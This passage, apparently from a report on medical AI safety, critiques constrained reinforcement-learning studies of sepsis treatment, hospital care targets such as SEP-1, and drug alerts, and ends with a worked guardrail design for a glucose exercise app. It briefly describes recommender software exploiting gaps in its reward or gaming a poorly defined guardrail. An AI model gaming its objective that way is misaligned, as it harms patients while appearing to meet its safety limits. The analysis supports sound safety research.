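| 0.5 | 5 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If events are mild, each tightening of the ceiling worsens health outcomes. If they are severe, the app does more harm than good without a ceiling, and the best ceiling is 1. Tightening it further worsens outcomes because the app has to replace walks with rest.

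A limit can improve health in this way, but it cannot raise the highest reward the software could earn. Every policy that meets the limit was also available without it:

$$\max_{\pi:\,J_C(\pi)\le d} J_R(\pi)\ \le\ \max_{\pi} J_R(\pi).$$

When researchers report that software earned more reward with a limit than without one, the limit alone cannot explain the difference. The unrestricted software may have failed to find its best policy, or the researchers may have tested it in different conditions from those it was trained in.

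### The case that safety is nearly free

Four studies of sepsis treatment report that guardrails greatly improved safety with little or no loss in patient outcomes. All four used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records, or simulators built from it. None of them treated patients according to the software's recommendations.

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) retrained the AI Clinician, the sepsis recommender described earlier, with a penalty for four kinds of hazardous decision. In the records they used, clinicians had made 21,489 such decisions at 984,269 decision points. The original AI Clinician would have made 20,079 and the retrained version 18,929. Retraining lowered the policy's estimated value from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the clinicians.

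Zhang and Mi (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, tested a method called CPQ-IQL on ICU-Sepsis, a simulated benchmark. During training, a Lagrange multiplier discouraged breaches of four rules based on international guidelines. The violation rate was still 22.88%, although this was the lowest of the methods they tried. They then added a filter that checked each decision before it took effect. The filter changed about 21% of decisions and cut the violation rate to 0.41%, a fall of 98.2% (the paper's abstract gives 97.2%).

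In the other two studies, safer software also appeared to treat patients better. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) simulated one patient and limited blood lactate, which rises when tissues receive too little oxygen. The best software with this limit achieved a better organ-failure score than any software without it. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used two kinds of guardrail. A "guardian" kept the software close to the combinations of patient state and treatment found in the records, and further limits discouraged low blood oxygen and low urine output. The study reported that the software earned 51% more reward than clinicians and had an estimated mortality 78% lower than theirs.

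These results suggest that ruling out dangerous treatments should remove very little benefit, because dangerous treatments are usually bad ones. Festor and colleagues conclude that the "commonly perceived trade-off between performance and safety" is not really apparent in their study.

The argument depends on three premises. The harm signal must track real harm, or the reported gain in safety may not be real. The evaluation must be valid, or a real loss may go unnoticed. The records or simulator must also include cases in which the safer treatment brings less benefit, because without them no guardrail would appear to reduce benefit.

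### Does the harm signal track real harm?

Festor and colleagues based their definitions of hazards on expert opinion and published research. Pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury. Central venous pressure is a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

| Hazard | Patient's state | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it in that state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low blood pressure | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 54% |
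| Too much vasopressor | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | The maximum dose | 2.5% |
| Too little fluid | Arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 54% |
| Too much fluid | Normal arterial pressure, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid, central venous pressure of 15 or more | The maximum dose | 37% |

The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians in every category except too little fluid, where the difference was not significant. But clinicians left very low blood pressure untreated more than half the time, which is reason to doubt the definition of a hazardous decision as well as the clinicians. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less ill on other measures, so doctors may have chosen to tolerate the low pressure. Some were probably receiving end-of-life care, although the researchers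 had tried to exclude such patients. Doctors may also give high doses of vasopressors deliberately, for instance to keep blood pressure unusually high after some brain haemorrhages.

A guardrail based on these definitions would sometimes prevent a mistake and sometimes overrule a good decision. The retrained AI Clinician recommended low-dose vasopressors more often, possibly to correct untreated low blood pressure. That would help patients whose doctors had missed the problem, but expose others to a drug they did not need. The researchers did not compare patient outcomes after hazardous decisions with those after other decisions, so the fall in hazardous decisions from 20,079 to 18,929 is not a count of injuries avoided.

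Lactate is a better-established warning sign, but Wang and colleagues set the limit very high, at 8.5 millimoles per litre. They acknowledge that doctors consider levels above 2 abnormal and that levels above 4 are associated with significantly higher mortality. Their test also ignored the first 20 hours of a 96-hour simulation. Under the software that met the limit in every run, simulated patients still had an average lactate of 6.23, so a patient described as "safe" in this study is still dangerously ill.

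Zhang and Mi counted guideline breaches, which are an even less direct measure of injury because some breaches are good care for an unusual patient. All these signals help identify decisions that deserve review, but they are less suitable for calculating how much harm a guardrail prevents.

### Is the evaluation valid?

The AI Clinician's estimated value fell by 9.5 points after retraining, but the two values are on different scales. The original reward depended only on survival 90 days after admission. The new one also subtracted 30 points for each hazardous decision, and Festor and colleagues point out that this alone would lower the estimate. A rough calculation suggests how much. The retrained policy makes hazardous decisions 1.9% of the time. Over the 18 decisions in three days of treatment, the average penalty per patient would be

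$$18\times 0.019\times 30\approx 10\ \text{points},$$

which is enough to account for the whole fall.

Survival may therefore not have fallen, but the study cannot establish this. Its estimates also look too optimistic to reveal a small drop. For example, if survival scored 100 and death scored −100, a value of 99.5 would mean almost every patient survived, which is not credible for sepsis in intensive care. Scoring both policies on survival alone would at least have made them comparable.

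Zhang and Mi's abstract reports a survival rate of 78.4% for CPQ-IQL without the filter but gives no rate for the filtered policy. The unfiltered rate is a poor guide to the filtered one. If each patient had ten decisions and the filter changed 21% of them independently, about nine in ten patients would receive at least one different treatment, and survival could have risen or fallen. A filter added after training can also disrupt a plan that depended on the blocked action, as happened in the exercise app's two-day example.

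The 78% fall in mortality reported by Yan and colleagues is the most striking claim in the four studies, so it needs more scrutiny. They tested four learning methods with and without the guardian. Two of them, CQL and CCQL, learn directly from the records. CQL lowers the estimated value of actions that the records do not contain, and CCQL is a variant from *Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications*. The other two, TRPO and CPO, are trained on a simulator built from the records. Only the CPO version also had the limits on blood oxygen and urine output. Clinicians' treatment decisions had a mean reward of 73.5 and a mortality rate of 6.32%.

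| Method | Mean reward without guardian | Mean reward with guardian | Estimated mortality without guardian | Estimated mortality with guardian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 93.3 | 110.3 | 4.86% | 5.53% |
| CCQL | 87.6 | 108.4 | 4.81% | 5.17% |
| TRPO | 7.4 | 112.3 | Not available | 2.32% |
| CPO with physiological limits | 7.7 | 111.0 | Not available | 1.38% |

For CQL and CCQL, the guardian raised both the reward and the estimated mortality, so the two measures disagree about whether it improved treatment. The increases in mortality, of 0.67 and 0.36 percentage points, are larger than the standard deviations across the study's five runs, which is some evidence that the guardian worsened patient outcomes. The results also show that the reward, which rises as organ function improves, can't be used as a substitute for survival.

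The mortality figures come from simulated patients. The software starts with a real patient's condition and chooses a treatment. A model then predicts the patient's next condition from the records of similar patients. This repeats until the simulation ends or the patient reaches a "dead" state, and the estimated mortality is the share of simulated patients who die. The 13 features that describe a patient do not include death, so the result also depends on how the model classifies a patient as dead.

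TRPO and CPO trained on the same kind of model that later scored them. If the model wrongly predicts that a treatment saves lives, these methods can learn to use that treatment and score better for it. This could explain why their estimates of 2.32% and 1.38% are far below those of CQL and CCQL, which did not train on the model. TRPO and CPO may also have learned better policies. Testing all four on a model built from another hospital's records would help distinguish between the two explanations.

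Like other estimates from old records, the model's estimate can also make a treatment look better than it is because of doctors' unrecorded impressions. The guarded CPO policy matched the clinicians' treatment in only about 55% of decisions, so its predicted benefit relies heavily on comparisons that this bias could distort. If the estimate were correct, different doses of two existing treatments would prevent 49 deaths per 1,000 patients. An effect that large would be extraordinary, and the study justifies testing for it further but not expecting it.

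Other researchers also doubt the standard measures. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026), scheduled for a November conference, argues that common metrics such as fitted Q-evaluation cannot detect one harmful form of imitation in these policies.

### Do safety and benefit ever conflict in the test?

The lactate study has the result most favourable to guardrails and the clearest explanation for it. Wang and colleagues compared two methods that enforce the limit, CPO and its variant PCPO, with two that do not, TRPO and SAC. Each method reassessed the simulated patient up to eight times, either at equal intervals or at times the method selected. Lower organ-failure scores are better.

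| Timing | Method | Lactate limit | Runs that stayed within the limit | Organ-failure score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by software | CPO | Yes | 100% | 7.85 |
| Chosen by software | PCPO | Yes | 99.6% | 7.92 |
| Chosen by software | TRPO | No | 3.2% | 8.59 |
| Chosen by software | SAC | No | 25.8% | 8.92 |
| Equal intervals | CPO | Yes | 0.6% | 8.15 |
| Equal intervals | PCPO | Yes | 4.6% | 8.06 |
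| Equal intervals | TRPO | No | 0.2% | 8.08 |
| Equal intervals | SAC | No | 0% | 8.25 |

When decisions were equally spaced, the limit failed in at least 95% of runs, so those results can't show how a working limit affects patient outcomes. When the software chose the timing, the limit held and the scores were better. Wang and colleagues suggest that the limit stopped the software from pursuing short-term reward at the expense of the patient's stability. But the software's discount factor of 0.997 already gave the eighth decision 98% of the weight of the first, so it favored short-term reward only slightly.

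A more likely explanation is that TRPO and SAC did not learn very well. Both scored worse when they could choose the timing than when they could not, even though equal intervals were among the schedules they could choose. A learner that found the best policy would not do worse with more freedom, at least when tested on the reward and conditions it trained with. The researchers also trained only one policy per method, so chance in training could explain some of the differences. A limit can usefully guide a weak learner towards better policies, but a better learner might do as well without it.

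The simulator itself also favours the limit. Wang and colleagues based it on equations for six measurements, including these two for lactate and urine output:

$$\frac{dL}{dt}=aV+bH-cL^{+}-gF,$$

$$\frac{dU}{dt}=pF-qL^{+}-rV.$$

Here $L$ is lactate, $U$ is urine output, $V$ is the vasopressor dose and $F$ is the fluid rate. $H$ grows as blood oxygen falls below its usual level, $L^{+}$ is the amount by which lactate exceeds its usual level, and the other letters are positive constants. High lactate therefore reduces urine output. In the other equations, it also lowers blood oxygen, impairs consciousness and worsens a marker of liver function. The organ-failure score includes all of these, so software that lowers lactate will also tend to improve its reward.

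The equations also leave out the main trade-offs of treatment. In the equations, vasopressors raise lactate and reduce urine output but bring no benefit, because blood pressure is not among the six measurements. Fluid improves oxygen, lactate and urine output and does no harm, although Festor and colleagues list excess fluid as one of their four hazards. A neural network adds corrections that may restore some of these trade-offs, but it learned them from the records of a single patient, who received only one course of treatment.

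Wang and colleagues also tested the methods in simulators built from groups of similar patients. Every method kept lactate below 8.5 with or without the limit, so the limit did not restrict treatment and could not have worsened patient outcomes. The researchers lowered the limit to 3.5 to tell the methods apart.

*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), a later and broader benchmark from many of the same researchers, provides simulators for individual patients, groups and whole populations, and reports the benefit of treatment separately from its safety. According to its comparison, ICU-Sepsis does not support safety checks over the whole course of treatment. MedGym's sepsis version still combines an organ-failure reward with a lactate limit, so it may have the same bias towards finding that safety limits do not worsen patient outcomes. MedGym's second condition, dangerously low blood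 pressure, could be a harder test because the reward centres on raising the pressure, while the safety limits concern other measurements.

Real patient records contain conflicts between guardrails and patient outcomes, but these can be hard to see. Clinicians gave the maximum vasopressor dose in only 2.5% of decisions where blood pressure was already high, and some of those patients may have needed it. A policy that never recommends the dose in these cases would look safer and barely change average outcomes, but it would fail the few patients for whom the dose was the right treatment.

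The conflict between guardrails and outcomes is clear with insulin, because the same effect that lowers high blood sugar can lower it too far. In the DURABLE analysis described earlier, a ceiling on early hypoglycaemia reduced the estimated improvement in HbA1c by 0.09 percentage points, or about 5%. This is stronger evidence that a guardrail can reduce the benefit of treatment than any of the sepsis results, because the data came from a randomised trial, where doctors' unrecorded impressions did not determine who received which regimen. Many patients would accept a slightly smaller improvement in HbA1c in exchange for fewer episodes of hypoglycaemia.

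Guardrails are therefore likely to reduce the benefit to patients only slightly when the excluded treatment is also ineffective, as with more fluid for a patient who already has too much. They are likely to reduce it more when the same action produces both the benefit and the harm, as with insulin, hard exercise, and vasopressors for a patient in shock. The sepsis studies do not establish that guardrails preserve nearly all the benefit even for sepsis, because each study leaves at least one of the three premises in doubt.

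### How to report a trade-off curve

Testing a guardrail at several levels of strictness produces a trade-off curve, which shows how the outcome changes as the limit tightens, while a single comparison with and without the guardrail gives only two points. Festor and colleagues chose their 30-point penalty by trial and error because it was large enough to change the policy. They could have retrained the AI Clinician with penalties of 0, 10, 30 and 100, then plotted each version's estimated survival against its rate of hazardous decisions.

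To plot how patient outcomes change as a guardrail tightens, researchers should vary only its limit and keep the learning method, data and test the same. They should score every policy on the same health outcome, without subtracting penalties. The limits should range from none to one tight enough to clearly reduce benefit. If even the tightest limit does not reduce benefit, the test probably contains no conflict between safety and benefit. Researchers should also report how many decisions the guardrail changed, because a limit that changes none has not been tested.

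Each point on a curve of patient outcomes against guardrail strictness needs several training runs, because results vary by chance from run to run. Wang and colleagues varied the limit used in training from 2.8 to 3.3, with up to ten reassessments. The organ-failure score rose and fell without a consistent pattern. CPO kept lactate within bounds in nearly all runs at some settings but did worse at others. If training always found the best policy, loosening a limit could never reduce the reward. The irregular curve therefore means that differences between training runs, or noise in the test, are hiding the effect of the limit, so the curve can't be used to estimate how much the guardrail worsens outcomes.

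The curve for patients' health can peak, as it does in the exercise app when events are severe, so researchers should plot health as well as reward and mark existing care on the same graph. They should also draw separate curves for patients who might need the excluded treatment, such as those with a brain haemorrhage in the sepsis records, because a flat average curve can hide a steep loss in a small group.

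The most convincing trade-off curve would come from a trial that randomised patients to the same recommender under one of two or three limits, all acceptable to clinicians, and compared both harm and benefit. Detecting a small loss of benefit would take a large trial. If HbA1c varies between patients with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, a trial would need about 2,600 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.09 points between groups.

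## How badly specified guardrails fail in clinical settings

A guardrail can work exactly as written and still fail to protect patients if its designers defined the harm badly. They may have chosen the wrong measure or cut-off, stopped counting harm too early, or blocked treatment that some patients need.

The best-documented clinical cases come from prescribing alerts and hospital care targets. An alert warns a doctor about a risky order, and a care target scores a hospital on whether it gave a specified treatment in time. Both follow fixed rules. For recommenders that learn, the evidence is mainly policies checked against old records and failures that researchers have predicted. One such check, described earlier, found that a sepsis system often recommended sudden jumps in vasopressor dose, a hazard its reward did not account for. As Zhao explains, a policy can exploit an omission in its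 reward and still be mathematically optimal.

Doctors working under a target are an imperfect model for software because they can refuse to follow a rule that would hurt a patient. A recommender can do this only if its designers foresaw the case. Doctors can also improve a score by changing how they document care, which most recommenders cannot do. The hospital cases therefore show how a rule can go wrong, but not how often a recommender would go wrong in the same way.

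### Measuring the wrong thing

Suppose a health app tries to limit the burden on patients by requiring that no more than 2% of them switch off notifications each month. Version A sends one prompt a day to 1,000 patients, of whom 20 switch off notifications and 30 delete the app. Version B sends three prompts a day to another 1,000, of whom 15 switch off notifications and 120 delete the app. Version B has the lower opt-out rate (1.5% against 2%), although 135 patients stopped receiving its prompts, compared with 50 for version A. Most of the annoyed patients deleted the app without looking for the setting and could not opt out afterwards. Software that adjusts its prompts to satisfy this guardrail could learn to send more of them.

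Zhao makes a related point about missing replies, which can reflect disengagement and should not count as a neutral outcome.

A measure can also record a failure when no patient was harmed. SEP-1, the US government's measure of hospital sepsis care, requires several steps within set times and fails any case that misses one. One step is a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood. During a shortage of culture bottles that began in July 2024, doctors at two hospitals rationed the test and their SEP-1 scores fell. Ryder, Cawcutt and colleagues (2026), in *Are SEP-1 and blood culture stewardship at odds?*, reviewed the cases without cultures and found that most of these patients had safely gone without the test, with no demonstrable harm.

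Even the starting time for SEP-1 can be uncertain, so a hospital's score can depend partly on who reviews its records. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which staff reviewing the same records agreed on the starting time in only 36% of cases.

For the app, designers can follow everyone who started and count how many still use it on a fixed date. This would show that 12% of version B's patients had deleted it, compared with 3% of version A's. Staff could contact a random sample of those who left to find out whether they were annoyed or had recovered. But people who ignored the app may also ignore a survey about it, so if 30 of the 120 reply, their answers may not represent the other 90.

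### A threshold that does not suit the patient

SEP-1 requires that sepsis patients with low blood pressure or a lactate level of at least 4 millimoles per litre receive 30 millilitres of intravenous fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours. That is 2.4 litres for an 80 kg patient. A patient with a weak heart may be unable to circulate so much extra fluid, and some of it can collect in the lungs. Nguyen and colleagues report criticism that strict requirements encourage doctors to give the fixed volume even to patients with little heart or lung reserve.

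Researchers have not shown how often this hurts anyone. In *Complex Sepsis Presentations, SEP-1 Compliance, and Outcomes*, Rhee, Train and colleagues (2025) examined the records of 590 patients at four US teaching hospitals. Giving too little fluid was the most common reason for failing SEP-1, accounting for 79 of 255 failures. Heart failure, which can make the full volume unsafe, was present in 25.5% of patients whose care failed and 20.6% of those whose care passed, a difference that chance could explain. Some doctors may still have given less fluid because they judged the full volume unsafe.

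Researchers also disagree about whether SEP-1 saves lives. *The Effect of Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Management Bundle (SEP-1) Compliance* (Ford, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 17 observational studies. Twelve compared patients whose care complied with SEP-1 to patients whose care did not, and five of these found lower mortality with compliance, at least in some patients. The largest of the five covered about 246,000 people on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, and found mortality 5.7 percentage points lower with compliance. Another five studies compared mortality before and after hospitals adopted SEP-1. Only one found an improvement, and it did not adjust for the existing trend. Ford and colleagues judged that none of the 17 studies had a low risk of bias.

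Rhee and colleagues show one likely source of bias. Before adjustment, patients who received compliant care had 0.60 times the odds of dying in hospital. But patients whose care did not comply tended to be older and sicker, and fewer had a fever to point doctors towards infection. After adjustment for such differences, the odds ratio was 1.08, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.61 to 1.91, a range that includes both a large benefit and a large harm. It is therefore unclear whether SEP-1 helps the average patient, and the evidence is weaker still for patients with heart failure.

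Designers of recommenders can reproduce the same problem when they turn guidelines into limits. In the sepsis study described earlier, giving high-dose vasopressors before adequate fluids counted as a violation. If "adequate" means 30 millilitres per kilogram for everyone, the constraint pushes the software to recommend the full volume for a patient with heart failure before it recommends high-dose vasopressors.

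One repair is to give fluid in stages and continue only while it improves the patient's circulation. In the ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 trial, described by Nguyen and colleagues, doctors gave further fluid only to patients who responded to it. Patients treated this way received less fluid and needed organ support for less time. Doctors also personalised the use of vasopressors, so the trial does not isolate the effect of the fluid rule. Testing a patient's response to fluid requires trained staff, and a recommender can use the result only if someone records it.

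A simpler fix is to keep the standard threshold but allow exceptions. Bob Wachter, a hospital physician writing for the Society of Hospital Medicine, suggests accepting a range of adherence, such as 80% to 100%, for some care targets. A doctor could then depart from the rule for an unusual patient without lowering the hospital's score. However, a doctor who forgot to give fluid would be counted the same way as one who withheld it for a good reason.

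### Missing data counted as safe

A patient takes off a glucose sensor on Friday evening, and the app receives no readings until Monday. If the app's code only counts low readings, it will classify the weekend as safe.

Suppose daily hard exercise sessions cause 5 low-sugar events per 1,000 days, but the sensor is off after 40% of the sessions, perhaps because sweat loosens the adhesive. The app then records about 3 events. Dividing by all 1,000 days gives a rate of 3 per 1,000, which is too low. Dividing by the 600 days with data gives the correct rate of 5, but only if low-sugar events are equally common with and without the sensor. If patients take it off because its alarms keep waking them, the days without data may be the most dangerous.

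When a guardrail treats missing data as safe, training the recommender can make the error worse. Any suggestion that leads patients to remove the sensor appears less harmful, so training favours it.

Medical researchers sometimes make the same assumption for good reasons. Rhee and colleagues treated missing laboratory values as normal. That probably made little difference, because no test was missing for more than 6.1% of patients and doctors may skip a test when they see no cause for concern. Missing data from a patient at home is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

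Hospital software can also lack information that is obvious at the bedside. In *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020) point out that electronic records omit some of the fluid a patient loses. They predict that the AI Clinician, the sepsis recommender described earlier, could therefore recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much, though they did not observe this failure. Zhao adds that a recorded action may be a treatment that was ordered but not delivered, so a safety rule could count fluid that the patient never received.

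Designers can fix the rule by recording each day as safe, harmful or unknown. Zhao argues that a system should act differently when it is uncertain, for instance by collecting more information, restricting its options or calling a person. If the exercise app has no recent glucose reading, it could remove the hard session and ask for a finger-prick test.

The average rate also needs a rule for unknown days. In the example, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 events per 1,000 days, if none of the 400 unknown days had one, to 403, if all of them did. The designers cannot show that the app meets its limit with such a wide range, so they should also cap the proportion of unknown days. But this caution most affects patients who cannot afford a sensor or whose skin reacts to it. The app might never suggest hard exercise to them, even when it would help.

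### Harm that moves to an unguarded outcome

An insulin recommender with a guardrail only against low blood sugar could satisfy it the easiest way, by reducing every dose and letting blood sugar run high. Time below 70 mg/dL might fall from 4% to 1% while time above 250 mg/dL rose from 5% to 15%, and the guardrail would measure only the first change.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, mentions a possible example of this kind of failure from heart surgery. A hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics, and surgical site infections then rose. This result was unusual in the review, where almost all the studies reported better prescribing and most of those that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit.

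Researchers have studied the problem more closely in pneumonia. In the early 2000s, US hospitals came under pressure to give pneumonia patients antibiotics within four hours of arrival. The public score counted only patients who left hospital with a diagnosis of pneumonia. When a doctor gave early antibiotics to a patient with an uncertain diagnosis, the case counted as a success if the patient had pneumonia and was excluded if the patient turned out to have heart failure instead. Treating every doubtful case could therefore raise a hospital's score but not lower it. Wachter writes that doctors had previously kept investigating such patients until the diagnosis was clear.

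Two before-and-after studies suggest that diagnosis became less accurate. *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics* (Kanwar, Brar and colleagues, 2007) compared patients admitted with suspected pneumonia in 2003 and 2005. The share given antibiotics within four hours rose from 53.8% to 65.8%, but the share whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 75.9% to 58.9%. Mortality did not change significantly.

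In *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, Welker, Huston and McCue (2008) studied what happened when the target for giving antibiotics was shortened from eight hours to four. The odds that a patient admitted with pneumonia met standard diagnostic criteria fell by 39%. The average wait for antibiotics fell only from 167 minutes to 158. It was already well under four hours, so the new target could do little to help the average patient.

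National data, however, showed no statistically significant change in pneumonia diagnoses or antibiotic use after public reporting began. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) analysed 13,042 emergency visits by adults with respiratory symptoms. Doctors diagnosed pneumonia in 10% of visits before public reporting and 11% after, and gave antibiotics in 34% before and 35% after.

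If accuracy fell from 76% to 59%, as in the study by Kanwar and colleagues, doctors would have to diagnose about 29% more patients to find the same number of true cases. Nationally, that would have raised the diagnosis rate from 10% to almost 13%. The observed rate was 11%, which is evidence against a national effect of that size but not against a smaller one. The national survey did not record whether diagnoses were correct or which hospitals had money at stake. The target probably led to unnecessary treatment in some hospitals, but the evidence does not show a national surge.

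The organisations responsible for the measure extended the limit to six hours and excluded patients with uncertain diagnoses. Wachter expected the new version to cause less harm but noted that the six-hour limit still lacked good evidence. Excluding uncertain diagnoses gives hospitals a reason to describe a late case as uncertain.

A more general fix is to add a guardrail against the opposite harm. The pneumonia target could have included a limit on antibiotics for patients without an infection, and the insulin recommender could have a limit on very high glucose. Someone still has to anticipate the second harm, and each extra test raises the chance of blocking a harmless policy.

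### A window that closes too early

The four-hour measure ended when the patient received the first dose, but antibiotics can cause harm long after that. For example, *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection, can follow antibiotic treatment by days or weeks. American Medical News (2008) reports that a study linked overuse of antibiotics under the target to a severe outbreak of this infection at a small rural hospital. A single outbreak is weak evidence about the target's overall effect, but the measure could not have detected the outbreak because it covered only the time up to the first dose.

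The exercise app has the same problem on a shorter timescale, because low blood sugar can occur up to 28 hours after vigorous exercise. Suppose hard sessions cause 5 events per 1,000 days, 2 in the first six hours and 3 later. If the guardrail counts only the first six hours and allows 2 events per 1,000 days, the app could suggest a hard session every day. It might even learn to suggest more late-evening sessions, if they shifted more of the events outside the window.

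Designers can extend the window to cover the period when the harm is known to appear. Medicare is making a similar change in sepsis care. The required SEP-1 steps end within six hours, but a new measure will count patients who return to hospital within 30 days. Hospitals will receive confidential results for two years before the measure affects their payments in fiscal 2030, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS finalizes 2.3% hospital pay bump, mandatory joint replacement model*.

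A longer window can also cause errors. Patients who die cannot be readmitted, so a hospital that tracks readmissions must track deaths too. In the exercise app, a 28-hour window overlaps the next day's suggestion. If a patient does a hard session at 6 p.m. on Monday, walks at 5 p.m. on Tuesday and has low blood sugar at 8 p.m., either activity could have caused it. Varying the suggestions at random would let researchers estimate the average effect of each activity, but not identify the cause of that particular low. The software also has to wait longer to learn from each session.

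### A limit so strict that patients wait for treatment

A randomised trial published in 2010 tested a guardrail against prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, whose researchers ran the trial, doctors saw so many ordinary computer warnings that they essentially ignored them. The team therefore built a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

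The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to this alert or to the hospitals' existing system, in which a pharmacist intervened. Clinicians went ten minutes without reordering the drug after 57.2% of alerts in the new alert group and 13.5% in the existing-system group. But the university's review board stopped the trial after six months because four patients in the new alert group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.

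Penn Medicine says that none of the four patients came to harm, but Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Brian Strom, who led the trial, as saying that the alert "actually hurt people".

The new alert fired 194 times. If clinicians had responded as they did in the other group, they would have reordered the drug about 85 more times, so there was one delayed treatment for about every 21 reorders avoided. The alert was worthwhile only if those 21 reorders would have led to more harm than one delay. The main result cannot show whether they would have, because it counted orders and not bleeding.

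The board at first refused to approve the trial because the alert seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the comparison group would be unethical. Without the trial, the hospitals might have installed the alert for everyone without noticing the delays.

A safer design would include a fast route for urgent cases. For instance, a doctor could release the first dose immediately by giving a reason, and a pharmacist could review the order before the second dose. The hospitals' own system relied on a call from a pharmacist, and about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, sometimes for good reason, as with some HIV patients. But a fast route weakens the guardrail, because busy doctors may also use it for routine orders if releasing a dose takes one click.

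A recommender that controls treatment directly needs the same kind of exception. Its designers should count delayed and missed treatments as harms when they test a hard limit.

### So many warnings that clinicians dismiss them

If designers avoid the danger of strict limits by turning every rule into a warning, clinicians may stop reading the warnings. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) explains that a large number of alerts can lead doctors to override important ones along with trivial ones. AHRQ PSNet, the US patient-safety agency's information service, also notes in its summary of the Philadelphia trial that clinicians ignore many warnings, particularly those that seem unimportant.

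In the trial's comparison group, doctors reordered the drug within ten minutes after 86.5% of alerts. With the nearly hard stop, they still did so after 42.8%. The trial covered only one pair of drugs, and the comparison group also had a pharmacist, so these are not typical override rates. But Strom described the pair as one of very few interactions "that have been shown to matter", so a trivial warning cannot explain the high figure. Some of the orders were probably justified.

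False alarms are common when the danger is rare. Suppose a hospital's patients deteriorate on 10 of 1,000 patient-days. The software raises an alert on 9 of those 10 days and on 10% of the other 990, which produces 99 false alarms. Staff who find that 11 in 12 alerts are false might respond to only a third of them and catch 3 of the 10 cases. With a stricter cut-off, the software might detect only 7 cases but raise 20 false alarms. If staff took these alerts more seriously and responded to 80% of them, they would catch between 5 and 6 cases.

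Nguyen and colleagues recommend adjusting thresholds, ranking alerts by urgency and suppressing redundant ones, such as a sepsis warning while staff are already resuscitating the patient. They also describe Sepsis Watch, a system in which a nurse reviews the software's output before anyone interrupts the treating doctor. Hospitals that used this approach gave antibiotics sooner.

However, faster treatment is only a proximal outcome, and the pneumonia target shows that speeding up treatment can reduce accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues describe another system that combined automated monitoring with nurses and remote specialists and raised SEP-1 compliance from 68.4% to 78.3%. This increase helps patients only to the extent that complying with SEP-1 improves their outcomes.

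In the monitoring example, the stricter cut-off would produce fewer alerts, but 3 deteriorating patients would trigger none, compared with 1 before. Staff need other ways to notice these patients, such as regular checks or a number that families can call. Even when doctors read an alert, they may fail to recognise unsafe advice.

### A better specification for the exercise app

Most of these failures could occur together in the exercise app. Suppose its guardrail reads: "Patients may report no more than 2 low-sugar events per 1,000 days." The code counts reports that patients make within six hours of a session and treats a missing report as no event.

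Suppose 1,000 patients use the app for ten days, and it suggests a hard session every day. Over 10,000 patient-days, the sessions cause 50 low-sugar events. Twenty occur in the first six hours, and patients report 16 of them, so the recorded rate is 1.6 per 1,000 patient-days. The app therefore appears to meet its limit and can keep suggesting hard sessions indefinitely, although the true rate is 5 per 1,000.

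The following table sets out a better version. Its numbers are illustrative, and clinicians and patients would have to agree the real ones.

| Part | Poor guardrail | Better guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | A low that the patient reports | Sensor glucose below 54 mg/dL for at least 15 minutes, or any low that requires another person's help. Time above 250 mg/dL has its own limit |
| Population | All current users together | Everyone on insulin who received a suggestion, including people who later left. Patients who do not feel their lows form a separate group |
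| Window | 6 hours after a session | 28 hours after a session |
| Threshold | 2 reports per 1,000 days | For each patient, no hard session if glucose is below 100 mg/dL or falling quickly. For each group, no more than 2 events per 1,000 days beyond those expected with rest |
| Missing data | No report means no event | No hard session without a reading in the past 15 minutes. Days with sensor gaps of more than 2 hours count as unknown, and a group with over 10% unknown days does not meet the limit |
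| Fallback | None | For a patient without a reading, rest and a request for a finger-prick test. For a group that does not meet the limit, no hard sessions until staff have reviewed the data |

If sensors covered 8,000 of the 10,000 patient-days and lows were equally common on the other days, they would record 40 of the 50 events. Leaving aside lows that would have happened anyway, that is 5 per 1,000 days with data, well above the limit. The 2,000 days without data would also exceed the 10% allowance. Either result would remove hard sessions from the app's options. If the app then suggested only gentle walks, events would fall to 1 per 1,000 days, but patients would be active for 6 fewer minutes a day.

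With the patients most at risk in a separate group, the average no longer obscures their results. The individual glucose rule also prevents some dangerous sessions before enough events have occurred for the group limit to take effect.

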